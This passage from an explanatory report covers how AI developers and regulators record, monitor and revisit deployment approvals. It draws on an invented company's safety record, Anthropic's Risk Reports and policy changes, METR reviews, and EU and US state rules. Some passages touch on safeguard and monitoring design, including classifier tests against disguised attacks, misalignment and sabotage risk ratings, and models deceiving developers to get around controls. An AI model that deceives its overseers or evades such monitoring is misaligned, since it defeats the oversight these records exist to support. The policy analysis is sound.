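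The company can turn a vague assumption such as "reviewers respond quickly" into an indicator by starting from the claim it supports. Claim 5 would be false if attackers learned something useful before a reviewer acted, so the indicator is the time between an alert and a reviewer's decision. Record 31 already sets the threshold at an hour. If an alert waits 70 minutes, the condition has failed, but claim 5 probably still holds because it allows for a day, so the review can be short.

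Someone must also own the measurement. It shouldn't be Hale or Novak, who would be judging their own work. Adeyemi could check the log every day and treat a gap in it as a breach, since the company can't show that a condition holds if it has no data. The other assumptions need similar treatment:

| Vague assumption | Measurement | Threshold for review | Owner | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers respond quickly | Time from alert to decision | Any alert over one hour, or a gap in the log | T. Adeyemi | Daily |
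| We have enough reviewers | Trained reviewers on the next fortnight's roster | Any shift without one | T. Adeyemi | Weekly |
| The classifier still works | Share of 400 new test attacks stopped | Below 93% | J. Marsh | Monthly |
| The approval covers the current model | Model version in the server logs | Any version except A | T. Adeyemi | Daily |

The roster is useful because it can reveal a problem before an alert goes unanswered. How often to check depends on how long the company can tolerate being wrong and how much work the check takes. The April classifier test took a working week, so repeating it weekly would keep the testers busy all the time. Automatically replaying the old attacks every night would take much less work and would catch a botched software update, but it wouldn't catch a new way of disguising an attack. Monitoring the independence of the two safeguards takes more work,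 because the test needs attacks that have already beaten the classifier, and 400 attempts yield only about 20.

Buhl and colleagues give similar advice for frontier AI. If a safety case includes an estimate of how often a model will refuse harmful requests, they recommend that the developer track the actual rate after release. They also recommend listing in advance which changes the safety case allows for and which would require an update. That could save much of the tracing, at least for changes the developer has thought of.

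### Explicit conditions in METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* applies the same idea to a whole company policy. It is a draft that developers behind the frontier can adapt. It treats their models as safe to develop and deploy, at least with respect to catastrophic risk, while three conditions hold: the models score below set limits on general benchmarks, they score below set limits on tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research, and the developer has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

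Each of these conditions sets a limit that the model must stay below. If the model exceeds any one limit, the developer must test more intensively for dangerous capabilities and adopt safeguards and security to match.

The template also has a place for an owner and a checking interval. A named role or team runs the tests, consults an outside auditor every three to six months, and tells the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the company when a model reaches a limit. It also forecasts when a model is likely to reach a limit, so that the company can prepare.

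METR leaves the limits blank but gives scores for comparison. On ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. A developer is supposed to choose a limit well below both scores.

The general limits are fixed scores based on the frontier as it was in early 2024. This is better than a condition such as "our models are behind the frontier", which could stay true forever if the leading companies kept improving, even if the developer's own models became dangerous. A developer can reach a fixed limit while still far behind the leaders.

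Deciding the consequence in advance also avoids arguments, as a launch approaches, about whether a breach is serious enough to matter. But all three conditions concern the model and its training, so they would not be breached if a safeguard failed or a reviewer left. METR also acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to dangerous capabilities. An approval that depends on safeguards, such as Record 31, needs conditions for those as well.

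### Safety cases that stop at approval

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI focus too narrowly on the decision to deploy. They object mainly to how these cases treat development. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the case for it. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found no serious problem. In older industries, the safety case starts with development and continues until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the AI literature covers monitoring after release, but they find its treatment of the rest of a system's life thin.

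Both parts of this criticism matter for tracing changes. Suppose the invented company had removed papers about dangerous pathogens from version A's training data, and attackers needed a day to learn anything useful because of this. Record 31 cites only the one-day figure, so an engineer who later trained the model on those papers would find nothing in the record connecting the new data with claim 5. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs could help capture such reasons earlier.

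Buhl and colleagues, whose work Feakins and colleagues criticise, had already recommended starting the safety case during development and updating it after release. But they wrote in 2024 that when and how to update it still needed technical and policy research, and suggested looking to software and autonomous vehicles for lessons. Indicators may help developers decide when to update a case, and change tracing may help them decide how, but engineers developed both methods for systems that change more slowly. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes. With AI, a developer may change the model, its prompts or its tools too quickly for anyone to maintain the case by hand, and AI tools may select or summarise the evidence.

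A company that builds on another developer's model has even less control. Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the company can't freeze the version it approved. It would need an indicator just to discover that the model had changed.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

No one can set a threshold for an assumption they don't know they are making. The outline of Record 31 contains at least one possible example. If the same team wrote both sets of test attacks, and real attackers behave differently, the evidence for claims 3 and 4 could fail together, but no arrow in the outline connects the two tests. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that their diagrams don't show how one piece of evidence depends on another, and they recommend a separate model for those links.

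Indicators can reveal some unknown assumptions if they measure a broad claim directly. A rise in collisions with pedestrians would show that a car doesn't avoid them reliably, whatever the cause. Koopman sees this as the purpose of an indicator, because the people who wrote the safety case may have forgotten something. But this approach works only if failures are common enough to count and visible when they happen. The invented company can't wait for biological attacks to find out whether its safeguards work, and a successful attacker might look like any other researcher.

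The alternative is to look for hidden assumptions before approval. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest searching a safety case for simplifications that aren't strictly true, then asking whether they are true enough for the decision. The assumption that the classifier and the monitor are independent would be an obvious candidate. Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to keep a register of what they don't understand and whether it matters, and to treat unease as a reason to look for flaws.

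Barrett and colleagues tried their approach on two cases, one involving a fictional robotics company that lets an AI agent write code for its products. They found that they could apply the approach and that doing so led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They did not test whether their questions reveal how well a real decision-maker understands a system, so the evidence is preliminary.

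The robotics case also raised timing problems. The agent might become more capable during the period that the safety claim covers. Its code might also already be in customers' robots when someone detects a problem, and switching off the agent would not remove that code. If the company can't undo the consequences of a false assumption, finding the error before approval is much better than relying on an indicator to reveal it later.

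## What AI developers write down now

Anthropic's Risk Reports have many of the same fields as Record 31, but each report covers several models. The company introduced them in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and published the second one in August. OpenAI writes more of its documents for a particular model or training run. Both companies also keep records that outsiders never see.

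### What goes into a Risk Report

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card that describes the model and its test results. It publishes Risk Reports on a schedule. In each report, the policy requires Anthropic to explain which catastrophes it considered and how it chose them, what tests showed about each model, and which safeguards it uses and how well they work. Anthropic must also estimate the remaining risk. The policy leaves out some of the fields in Record 31.

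| Field in Record 31 | What Anthropic's policy requires in a Risk Report |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Test results for each model, from Anthropic and, where appropriate, from outsiders |
| Residual risk | An estimate for each threat and an overall assessment |
| Decision | Whether the benefits justify the risk, and why |
| Responsible person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report |
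| Options considered and rejected | No requirement |
| Dissent | Colleagues' criticism goes to the approvers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic need not publish it |
| Validity conditions | No list required, but Anthropic must report noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described |
| Review date | Within six months |

The rule about reporting changes to safeguards partly makes up for the missing list. Anthropic also commits to trying hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk, so each description of a safeguard works a little like a validity condition. But a description doesn't specify how large a departure from it would undermine the conclusion. For example, "We run a classifier on customer traffic" would still be true if the classifier's success rate fell from 95% to 60%.

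The requirements are stricter when Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers. It must describe what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A later reviewer would especially need the information about competitors and how it affected the assessment, because competitors can change their safeguards without telling Anthropic.

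### When Anthropic has to write again

Since version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, a Risk Report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to be thorough, because staff wouldn't have to work in last-minute changes. But with up to six months between reports, the facts in one can be about seven months old by the time the next replaces it.

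Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used only by its employees could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. The company refined these rules in version 3.3, in May 2026.

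Both rules cover more capable models, so neither would apply if the invented company's classifier stopped working, because version A would be no more capable than before. Anthropic would presumably repair a broken safeguard at once, but under these rules it could wait until the next Risk Report to tell the public. The 30 days for an internal model also start when Anthropic reaches its determination, so the public may wait three months if the assessment takes two.

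Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, is an analysis of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, Anthropic corrected it and listed the corrections at the front. One of them clarified that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. This could matter a lot to a reviewer, because if an engineer later replaced a different component, the original wording would wrongly suggest that the tests had covered the old version of that component. Anthropic also narrowed some statements about risk to the kinds of misalignment it had found in Mythos Preview, so that readers wouldn't apply them to all future models.

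### The August 2026 report

The second Risk Report appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic therefore used the full 30 days. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the 186-page report as finding that two of the four threats were more serious than in February, though neither rose above "low".

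One of them was misalignment in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic repeated the "low" rating when it later assessed the risks of a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, and attributed it to "increased uncertainty" after those incidents. The company could therefore change the rating because it was less confident in the old one, without finding that its models had become more dangerous. A validity condition can lapse in the same way. The Fable 5.1 assessment refers to the August report for this judgment, so anyone revising it will need to look at both documents.

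The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but on weaker evidence. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best tests of this kind had saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. In February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, Anthropic (2026) had already written that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. The ratings from February and August are the same, but the reasons show that the conclusion now depends more on judgment and less on measurement, so a reviewer would want to know whose judgment it was.

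One disclosure concerned the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but didn't run the classifiers on its contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026. Contractors hold these conversations to give feedback on the models' answers, and there were 133 million of them in that period. That figure doesn't show how many contractors, if any, asked about weapons, and contractors are not anonymous customers. But Anthropic didn't notice the gap for most of a year, and rud.is describes the less favourable rating for ordinary chemical and biological weapons as a retroactive correction.

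The gap was already about nine months old when Anthropic published its first Risk Report. If any approval during those months was based on the classifiers running on all traffic, its basis was false, even though the classifiers may have worked perfectly wherever they ran. A daily comparison of the total number of conversations with the number the classifiers processed might have revealed the gap, but testing the classifiers more often would not have. Even the comparison would have failed if the person who set it up had counted only customers' conversations, an easy mistake if nobody thinks of contractors as users.

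It is fair to credit Anthropic for choosing to describe this in public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. His opinion of the company improved moderately, on the assumption that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Readers can't test that assumption by reading more carefully, which is the reason to have outside reviewers.

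### What METR's reviews add

Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for an outside safety researcher to meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust decides whether the public version omits too much. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for a review in other cases. Otherwise, Anthropic describes outside review as a practice it is working towards and treats as an experiment.

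Anthropic's reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid organisations that need repeat work from similar companies to survive. It asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the report's reasoning and evidence, and on whether the redactions hide anything relevant to their disagreements. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish their criticisms.

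METR (2026) reviewed the February section of the first Risk Report on automated research and development. The section argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models pose little catastrophic risk of this kind. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the section's evidence inadequate.

This combination makes the decision harder to review later. A correct conclusion is enough to go ahead today, but once a more capable model arrives, the developer needs to know which facts made the old conclusion correct, and it can't learn that from an argument with inadequate evidence. METR may have had good reasons of its own for agreeing, in which case some of the basis for trusting the conclusion is in METR's review rather than Anthropic's report.

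Some of METR's reasons also came from material the public can't read. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to indicate where this material had influenced their conclusions, so that readers can see which ones they can't fully check.

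The reviews also led to changes in the documents. METR wrote its updated review expecting Anthropic to revise the public version, and promised to update the review again if the final changes materially affected its opinions. It had followed the same procedure in March with an earlier document on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the February version and then a revised version on 3 March. Each pair of reviews has an appendix explaining what changed. Later readers can therefore tell which version METR assessed, just as they can tell from Record 31 which version of the model the testers used.

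### Published reasons for dropping a safeguard

Developers publish much more about the safeguards they use than about those they decided against. The closest public record of rejected safeguards is the change log in Anthropic's policy, which gives the company's reasons for weakening or dropping several commitments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. It issued five new versions between February and July 2026.

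In October 2024, for example, Anthropic removed protection against distillation attacks from its basic security standard. In such an attack, someone trains a new model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic explained that distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but that the models under the basic standard had not reached potentially harmful levels of capability. This reason is useful because someone can check it later. It would no longer hold if Anthropic found that a model under the basic standard had reached such a level.

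Other entries are harder to turn into conditions. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level before it had built models at the current one. It said the commitment was unnecessarily complex because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. Showing that this reason no longer holds would require an argument about the nature of AI progress. However, Anthropic replaced the commitment with a promise to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of required safeguards, which does provide a trigger for review.

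The largest change to Anthropic's policy came with version 3.0, which separated the company's own plans from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

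That explanation rests on a prediction about competitors that could be wrong, and the policy partly allows for this. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay its own models until it does. It makes a similar promise for periods when it has a clear lead. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Someone would have to gather that information regularly, but the conditions don't name anyone to do it.

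A change to a threshold can also alter when the next review happens, even if every safeguard stays the same. Under version 3.1, Anthropic's models could cross the threshold for automated research by doubling the rate of AI progress the company would expect without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so models improve as much as they would from a ninefold increase in computing power (3 × 3). Two ordinary years would give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if developers achieve that in one year.

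Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, so a model might have crossed the threshold in version 3.1. In version 3.4, Anthropic stated that it would not count this case, because steady progress might continue as before, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. This reason is plausible, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define. Because Anthropic published both versions, outsiders can ask whether a model below the new threshold would have crossed the old one.

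For most of its recent revisions, Anthropic also posts a marked-up copy that shows every change. It lists no such copy for version 3.0, a complete rewrite, so readers have to compare that version with the previous one themselves or rely on a summary.

All these entries concern Anthropic's general policy. They don't record what staff proposed for a particular model, what it would have cost, or who objected to dropping it. For instance, an engineer couldn't tell from the change log whether anyone had considered automatic suspension for Claude's users.

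### Records that stay inside the company

Anthropic sometimes reveals that an internal document exists without publishing it. In October 2024, it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as generating several answers and choosing the best one. It said that it had disclosed these limitations in an internal report and that it saw little risk of having seriously underestimated the models. In April 2026, it announced that it had finished a comprehensive internal report on how changes to its data retention rules could improve its safeguards. That report may well cover options the company turned down, but the public knows only that it is complete.

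Anthropic plans to keep central logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and have AI systems search them, as one of its measures for models that can automate AI research. The goal, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", is to find security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or by the AI systems themselves, and training that conflicts with the principles it has published for its models.

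Such logs would make some lapses much easier to detect. In the invented company, a search could show, on the day it happened, that engineers had moved a model's jobs to machines that the monitor doesn't read. But logs record what people and systems did, often without the reasons. They would show that Hale had left the reviewers' roster but not that Lind's approval depended on Hale. Without a list of validity conditions to compare with the logs, the AI system doing the search might treat Hale's move as an ordinary staffing change.

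The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public document in which Anthropic sets its own goals for better safeguards, is also less binding than the rules for Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company does not treat these goals as hard commitments, though it says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Anthropic will keep old versions of the roadmap available, report on its progress, and try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to meet it. Readers can therefore see when a goal has changed, but they may have to take Anthropic's word for the reason.

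Anthropic also commits to keeping an internal record of each report of noncompliance and what its investigation found. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the choices must include an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. When Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

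In March 2026, Anthropic published an update to this procedure that lets employees ask informally about possible violations. This could help with lapses that break no rule, but only if someone notices them. An engineer who noticed that the classifiers weren't reading contractors' chats might have been unsure whether this violated anything, and asking a question is easier than accusing a colleague.

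### OpenAI and other developers

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections against misuse. The Safety Advisory Group receives both before it makes its recommendation. Each report is therefore tied more closely to a single decision than an Anthropic Risk Report is, and someone looking for the basis of a release would have fewer pages to search.

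OpenAI's reviews between the stages of a model's life are well timed to catch a change in who uses the model. They are less useful after release, because a model that is already on sale has no further stage to trigger a review, though attackers may have spent a year learning to defeat its safeguards. A fixed schedule like Anthropic's would prompt another review, but it can be slow to catch a sudden change, such as giving employees access to a model the day after a report appears. A developer could use both arrangements, since they fail in different circumstances.

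OpenAI's September guidelines fill part of the gap during training. They make a run's continuation depend on its safety documentation, which comes closer than either company's other rules to setting conditions under which an individual decision remains valid. However, the guidelines don't apply to a model that customers have been using for months.

The twelve policies that METR compared in 2025, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, did not share a duty to reopen old approvals. Anthropic has since accepted a partial duty by agreeing to look back at certain internal deployments. For other decisions, such as releasing a model to the public, it requires an up-to-date risk assessment but not a comparison with the original reasons for the decision.

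### What outsiders cannot verify

Anthropic may redact a public Risk Report to obey the law, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to avoid helping attackers. Since version 3.4, it has had to disclose every redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason for each. The February report's table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can tell that something is missing. But nobody outside the company can tell when a fact was never included, whether staff left it out on purpose or, as with the contractors' chats in February, didn't know about it.

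A reader may also need several documents to understand one decision. Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy because the company handles legal requirements separately. It also gives some of its reasons in blog posts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described new protections after the security incidents that contributed to the change in Anthropic's misalignment rating. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Because the incidents had happened on other organisations' systems, it also asked every outside tester of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to good practices.

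These are sensible reasons for adding safeguards, but outsiders can't tell from them whether Anthropic has found all the incidents. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. The office of US Representative Casar sent a follow-up letter listing questions that Anthropic had "failed to fully answer". The office asked which models, kinds of test and period the runs covered, whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

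The answers would affect how much confidence to place in the August rating. If the 141,006 runs were all the relevant tests Anthropic had ever conducted, three incidents would be close to a complete count, provided the reviewers recognised every incident they saw. If the runs came from only a few months of testing, or from only one outside partner, there could be other incidents that nobody has looked for.

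## What laws and codes require of records and reviews

Representative Casar's office could ask Anthropic by letter how many test runs it had checked, but the company didn't have to answer. Regulators in the European Union can now demand information from developers, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what developers must publish, report and keep. The European rules come closest to requiring a decision record like Record 31. The state laws deal mainly with a developer's general safety policy and its reports on new models.

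### The Model Report in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the potential for large-scale harm. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to fulfil those duties. Signing the code is voluntary and isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that don't sign can show by other means that they comply.

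Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. In the report, the signatory justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, describes its safety margins and explains how it decided to go ahead. It must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. These are the negations of validity conditions. For example, Record 31 includes the validity condition that Hale and Novak answer every alert within an hour, so a Model Report would list their failure to do so.

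The Code doesn't require a threshold, an owner or a checking interval for each condition. A signatory could write "attackers become much better at evading our classifier", which is foreseeable enough but includes no number to check. Signatories also don't have to describe the options they rejected or any dissent. The requirements for evidence are stricter. Signatories must report all relevant test results, their assumptions about how people will use the model and the limitations of their safeguards, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. With samples from the classifier test in Record 31, the AI Office could judge whether the 400 attacks resembled anything a real attacker would write.

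### When a signatory must update its report

A signatory must update the Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- *One of the listed conditions "has materialised".* The developer said in advance what would undermine its justification, and it has now happened. Nobody needs to have suffered any harm.
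- *The model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" change materially.* Propensities are the model's tendencies, and affordances are roughly what its surroundings allow it to do. Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer could all count.
- *The model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems" change materially.* The model itself can stay the same. If customers connected version A to automated laboratory equipment, tests of its written answers would no longer cover the main risk.
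- *"Serious incidents and/or near misses" occur.* An incident with a similar model also counts, so one developer's accident can oblige another to reconsider its own report.
- *Developments undermine the "external validity" of the tests.* External validity is how well test results predict what happens outside the test. A much better testing method can also be a ground for updating, so an old result can go out of date even if nobody has touched the model.

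The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish a full reassessment and update the report before the new version reaches the market. The invented company would have to do this before giving version A a significant new tool. In other cases, such as a new type of attack, the developer should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. The developer must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days, but it must immediately provide an interim report with its justification and conditions.

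For its most capable models, a signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update for a model if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market in less than a month, or if it counts as at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

Signatories must also review their frameworks, the general policies behind the individual reports, every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that they are no longer following it. The review must cover every departure from the framework since the previous review and give the reasons. Each new version of a framework or Model Report needs a changelog that explains how and why it changed.

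The Code requires signatories to keep technical documentation, including descriptions of tests and safeguards, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and information about serious incidents for at least five years. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management, but the paragraph on those decisions doesn't mention a period. artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises the ten-year rule as covering safety and risk management records in general, which seems broader than the text. Signatories don't have to keep the information on key decisions in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. If a company waits until then, the people who knew the reasons for a decision may have left.

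The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model or order its recall. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Act, not the Code, sets the fines.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which train such models and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish, and review at least once a year, a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. If a developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification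 within 30 days.

The law doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out. Anthropic's decision to redefine its threshold for automated research would probably qualify, and correcting a job title wouldn't, but developers have to judge the cases in between.

Under SB 53, a large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results. For models that only its employees use, it must send summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The developer can redact its public documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but it must keep the redacted information for five years. The five-year requirement doesn't cover internal documents the developer never published,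 such as Record 31.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A developer can incur it by failing to publish a required document, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable once the developer puts it in its framework.

New York's version is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law omits the outside audits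 and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law, with the same annual review, 30-day deadline and five-year retention period. One difference is that New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk management task, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York's requirements could become more specific, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

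Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the law's requirements, with the reasons for them. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

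Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the audits in the Illinois Act the first "safety audits" that any state has required. However, the auditor assesses whether the developer complied with the Act's rules, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a company could be found to have fully followed a weak framework.

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
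|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Mainly large frontier developers | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Mainly large frontier developers |
| Main records | Framework; Model Report with a justification and the conditions that would defeat it | Framework; report on each new model; summaries of risk from internal use | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus an annual audit report |
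| Retention | 10 years for technical documentation; 5 for incidents; no period given for key decisions | 5 years for redacted information | 5 years for redacted information | As in California; audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus 5 years |
| What forces a review or update | An undermined justification; 6 months for the most capable models; 12 months for the framework | Annual framework review; a new or substantially modified model | As in California | As in California, plus the audit |
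| Deadline | Before a deliberate change reaches the market; otherwise a reasonable time | 30 days to publish and justify a material change to the framework | 30 days | 30 days; also 30 days to publish the audit |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Penalty | Set by the AI Act; the Commission can also have a model recalled | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

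These penalties are small for the companies they apply to. Even $3 million is 0.6% of the revenue at which a company becomes a large frontier developer. Damage to a company's reputation could matter more.

### Whether a silent lapse would oblige anyone to act

Suppose the invented company moves Hale to another project in July, leaving Novak as the only reviewer. Alerts that arrive on a Friday evening now wait until Monday. An attacker needs only a day to learn something useful, so the approval has lapsed, even though version A hasn't changed and nobody has attacked it.

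If the company had listed slow reviews as a condition in its Model Report, the Code would require an update, since the condition has materialised. Otherwise, the company would have to decide whether the missing reviewer materially undermined its justification. None of the other examples of grounds for an update mentions a weaker safeguard, although the fifth is broad enough that it might apply. The examples of grounds for reviewing the framework, which is the company's general policy, include safeguards becoming less effective. Hale's move could therefore be a clearer reason to review the framework than to update the report on version A.

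The company must also notice the lapse, because the deadline for the update starts when it becomes aware of the grounds. The Code requires monitoring after release, but the methods it suggests, such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws and searching public forums, would not reveal an empty shift on the roster. The six-month update might, but the company could claim the exemption from it because version A has the same capabilities and propensities as in May, unless the AI Office counted human reviewers among the model's affordances. The company would still have to review its framework within 12 months, but this might not include checking who answers the alerts for version A.

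The state laws would require even less. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or some other catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, so an empty shift would not qualify. The developer would have no new or substantially modified model to report on, and the annual review is about the framework. The quarterly summaries cover only internal use, and the developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made. New York's law is the same in these respects. None of the three laws resembles the nuclear industry's change-control rules, which require an operator to compare a planned change with the approved safety analysis.

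The company would break the state laws only if its framework promised something it had stopped doing. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the framework states that "a trained reviewer answers every alert within an hour", but a violation would be much harder to prove if it promises "timely human review". This gives developers a reason to keep their published commitments vague. The Code handles this better in one respect. A signatory risks less by being precise, because the immediate consequence of a failed condition is an updated report rather than a fine.

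An Illinois auditor might find the gap by comparing the roster with the framework, but only if the framework mentioned reviewers, and possibly a year late. Anthropic's classifiers missed its contractors' conversations for nearly a year, so an annual audit could easily have come too late to shorten that lapse by much.

### Legal exposure and candid records

The main objection to detailed records is that regulators, courts and opposing lawyers can demand them. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission can order a company to hand over internal documents during an investigation, before the agency has decided whether to bring a case.

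If someone used version A to make a weapon, a victim's lawyer would quote Marsh's dissent to show that the company had heard the safeguards might fail together and released the model anyway. A cautious lawyer might advise Marsh to raise such worries in person, or to write only that "further testing may be useful". Lind might prefer not to sign a statement that up to 5% of attacks could pass. Reviewers need these fields most, and people already tend to leave out weaknesses when no lawyer is involved. It's hard to tell how much legal risk adds to this, because nobody can count the objections that people decided not to write down.

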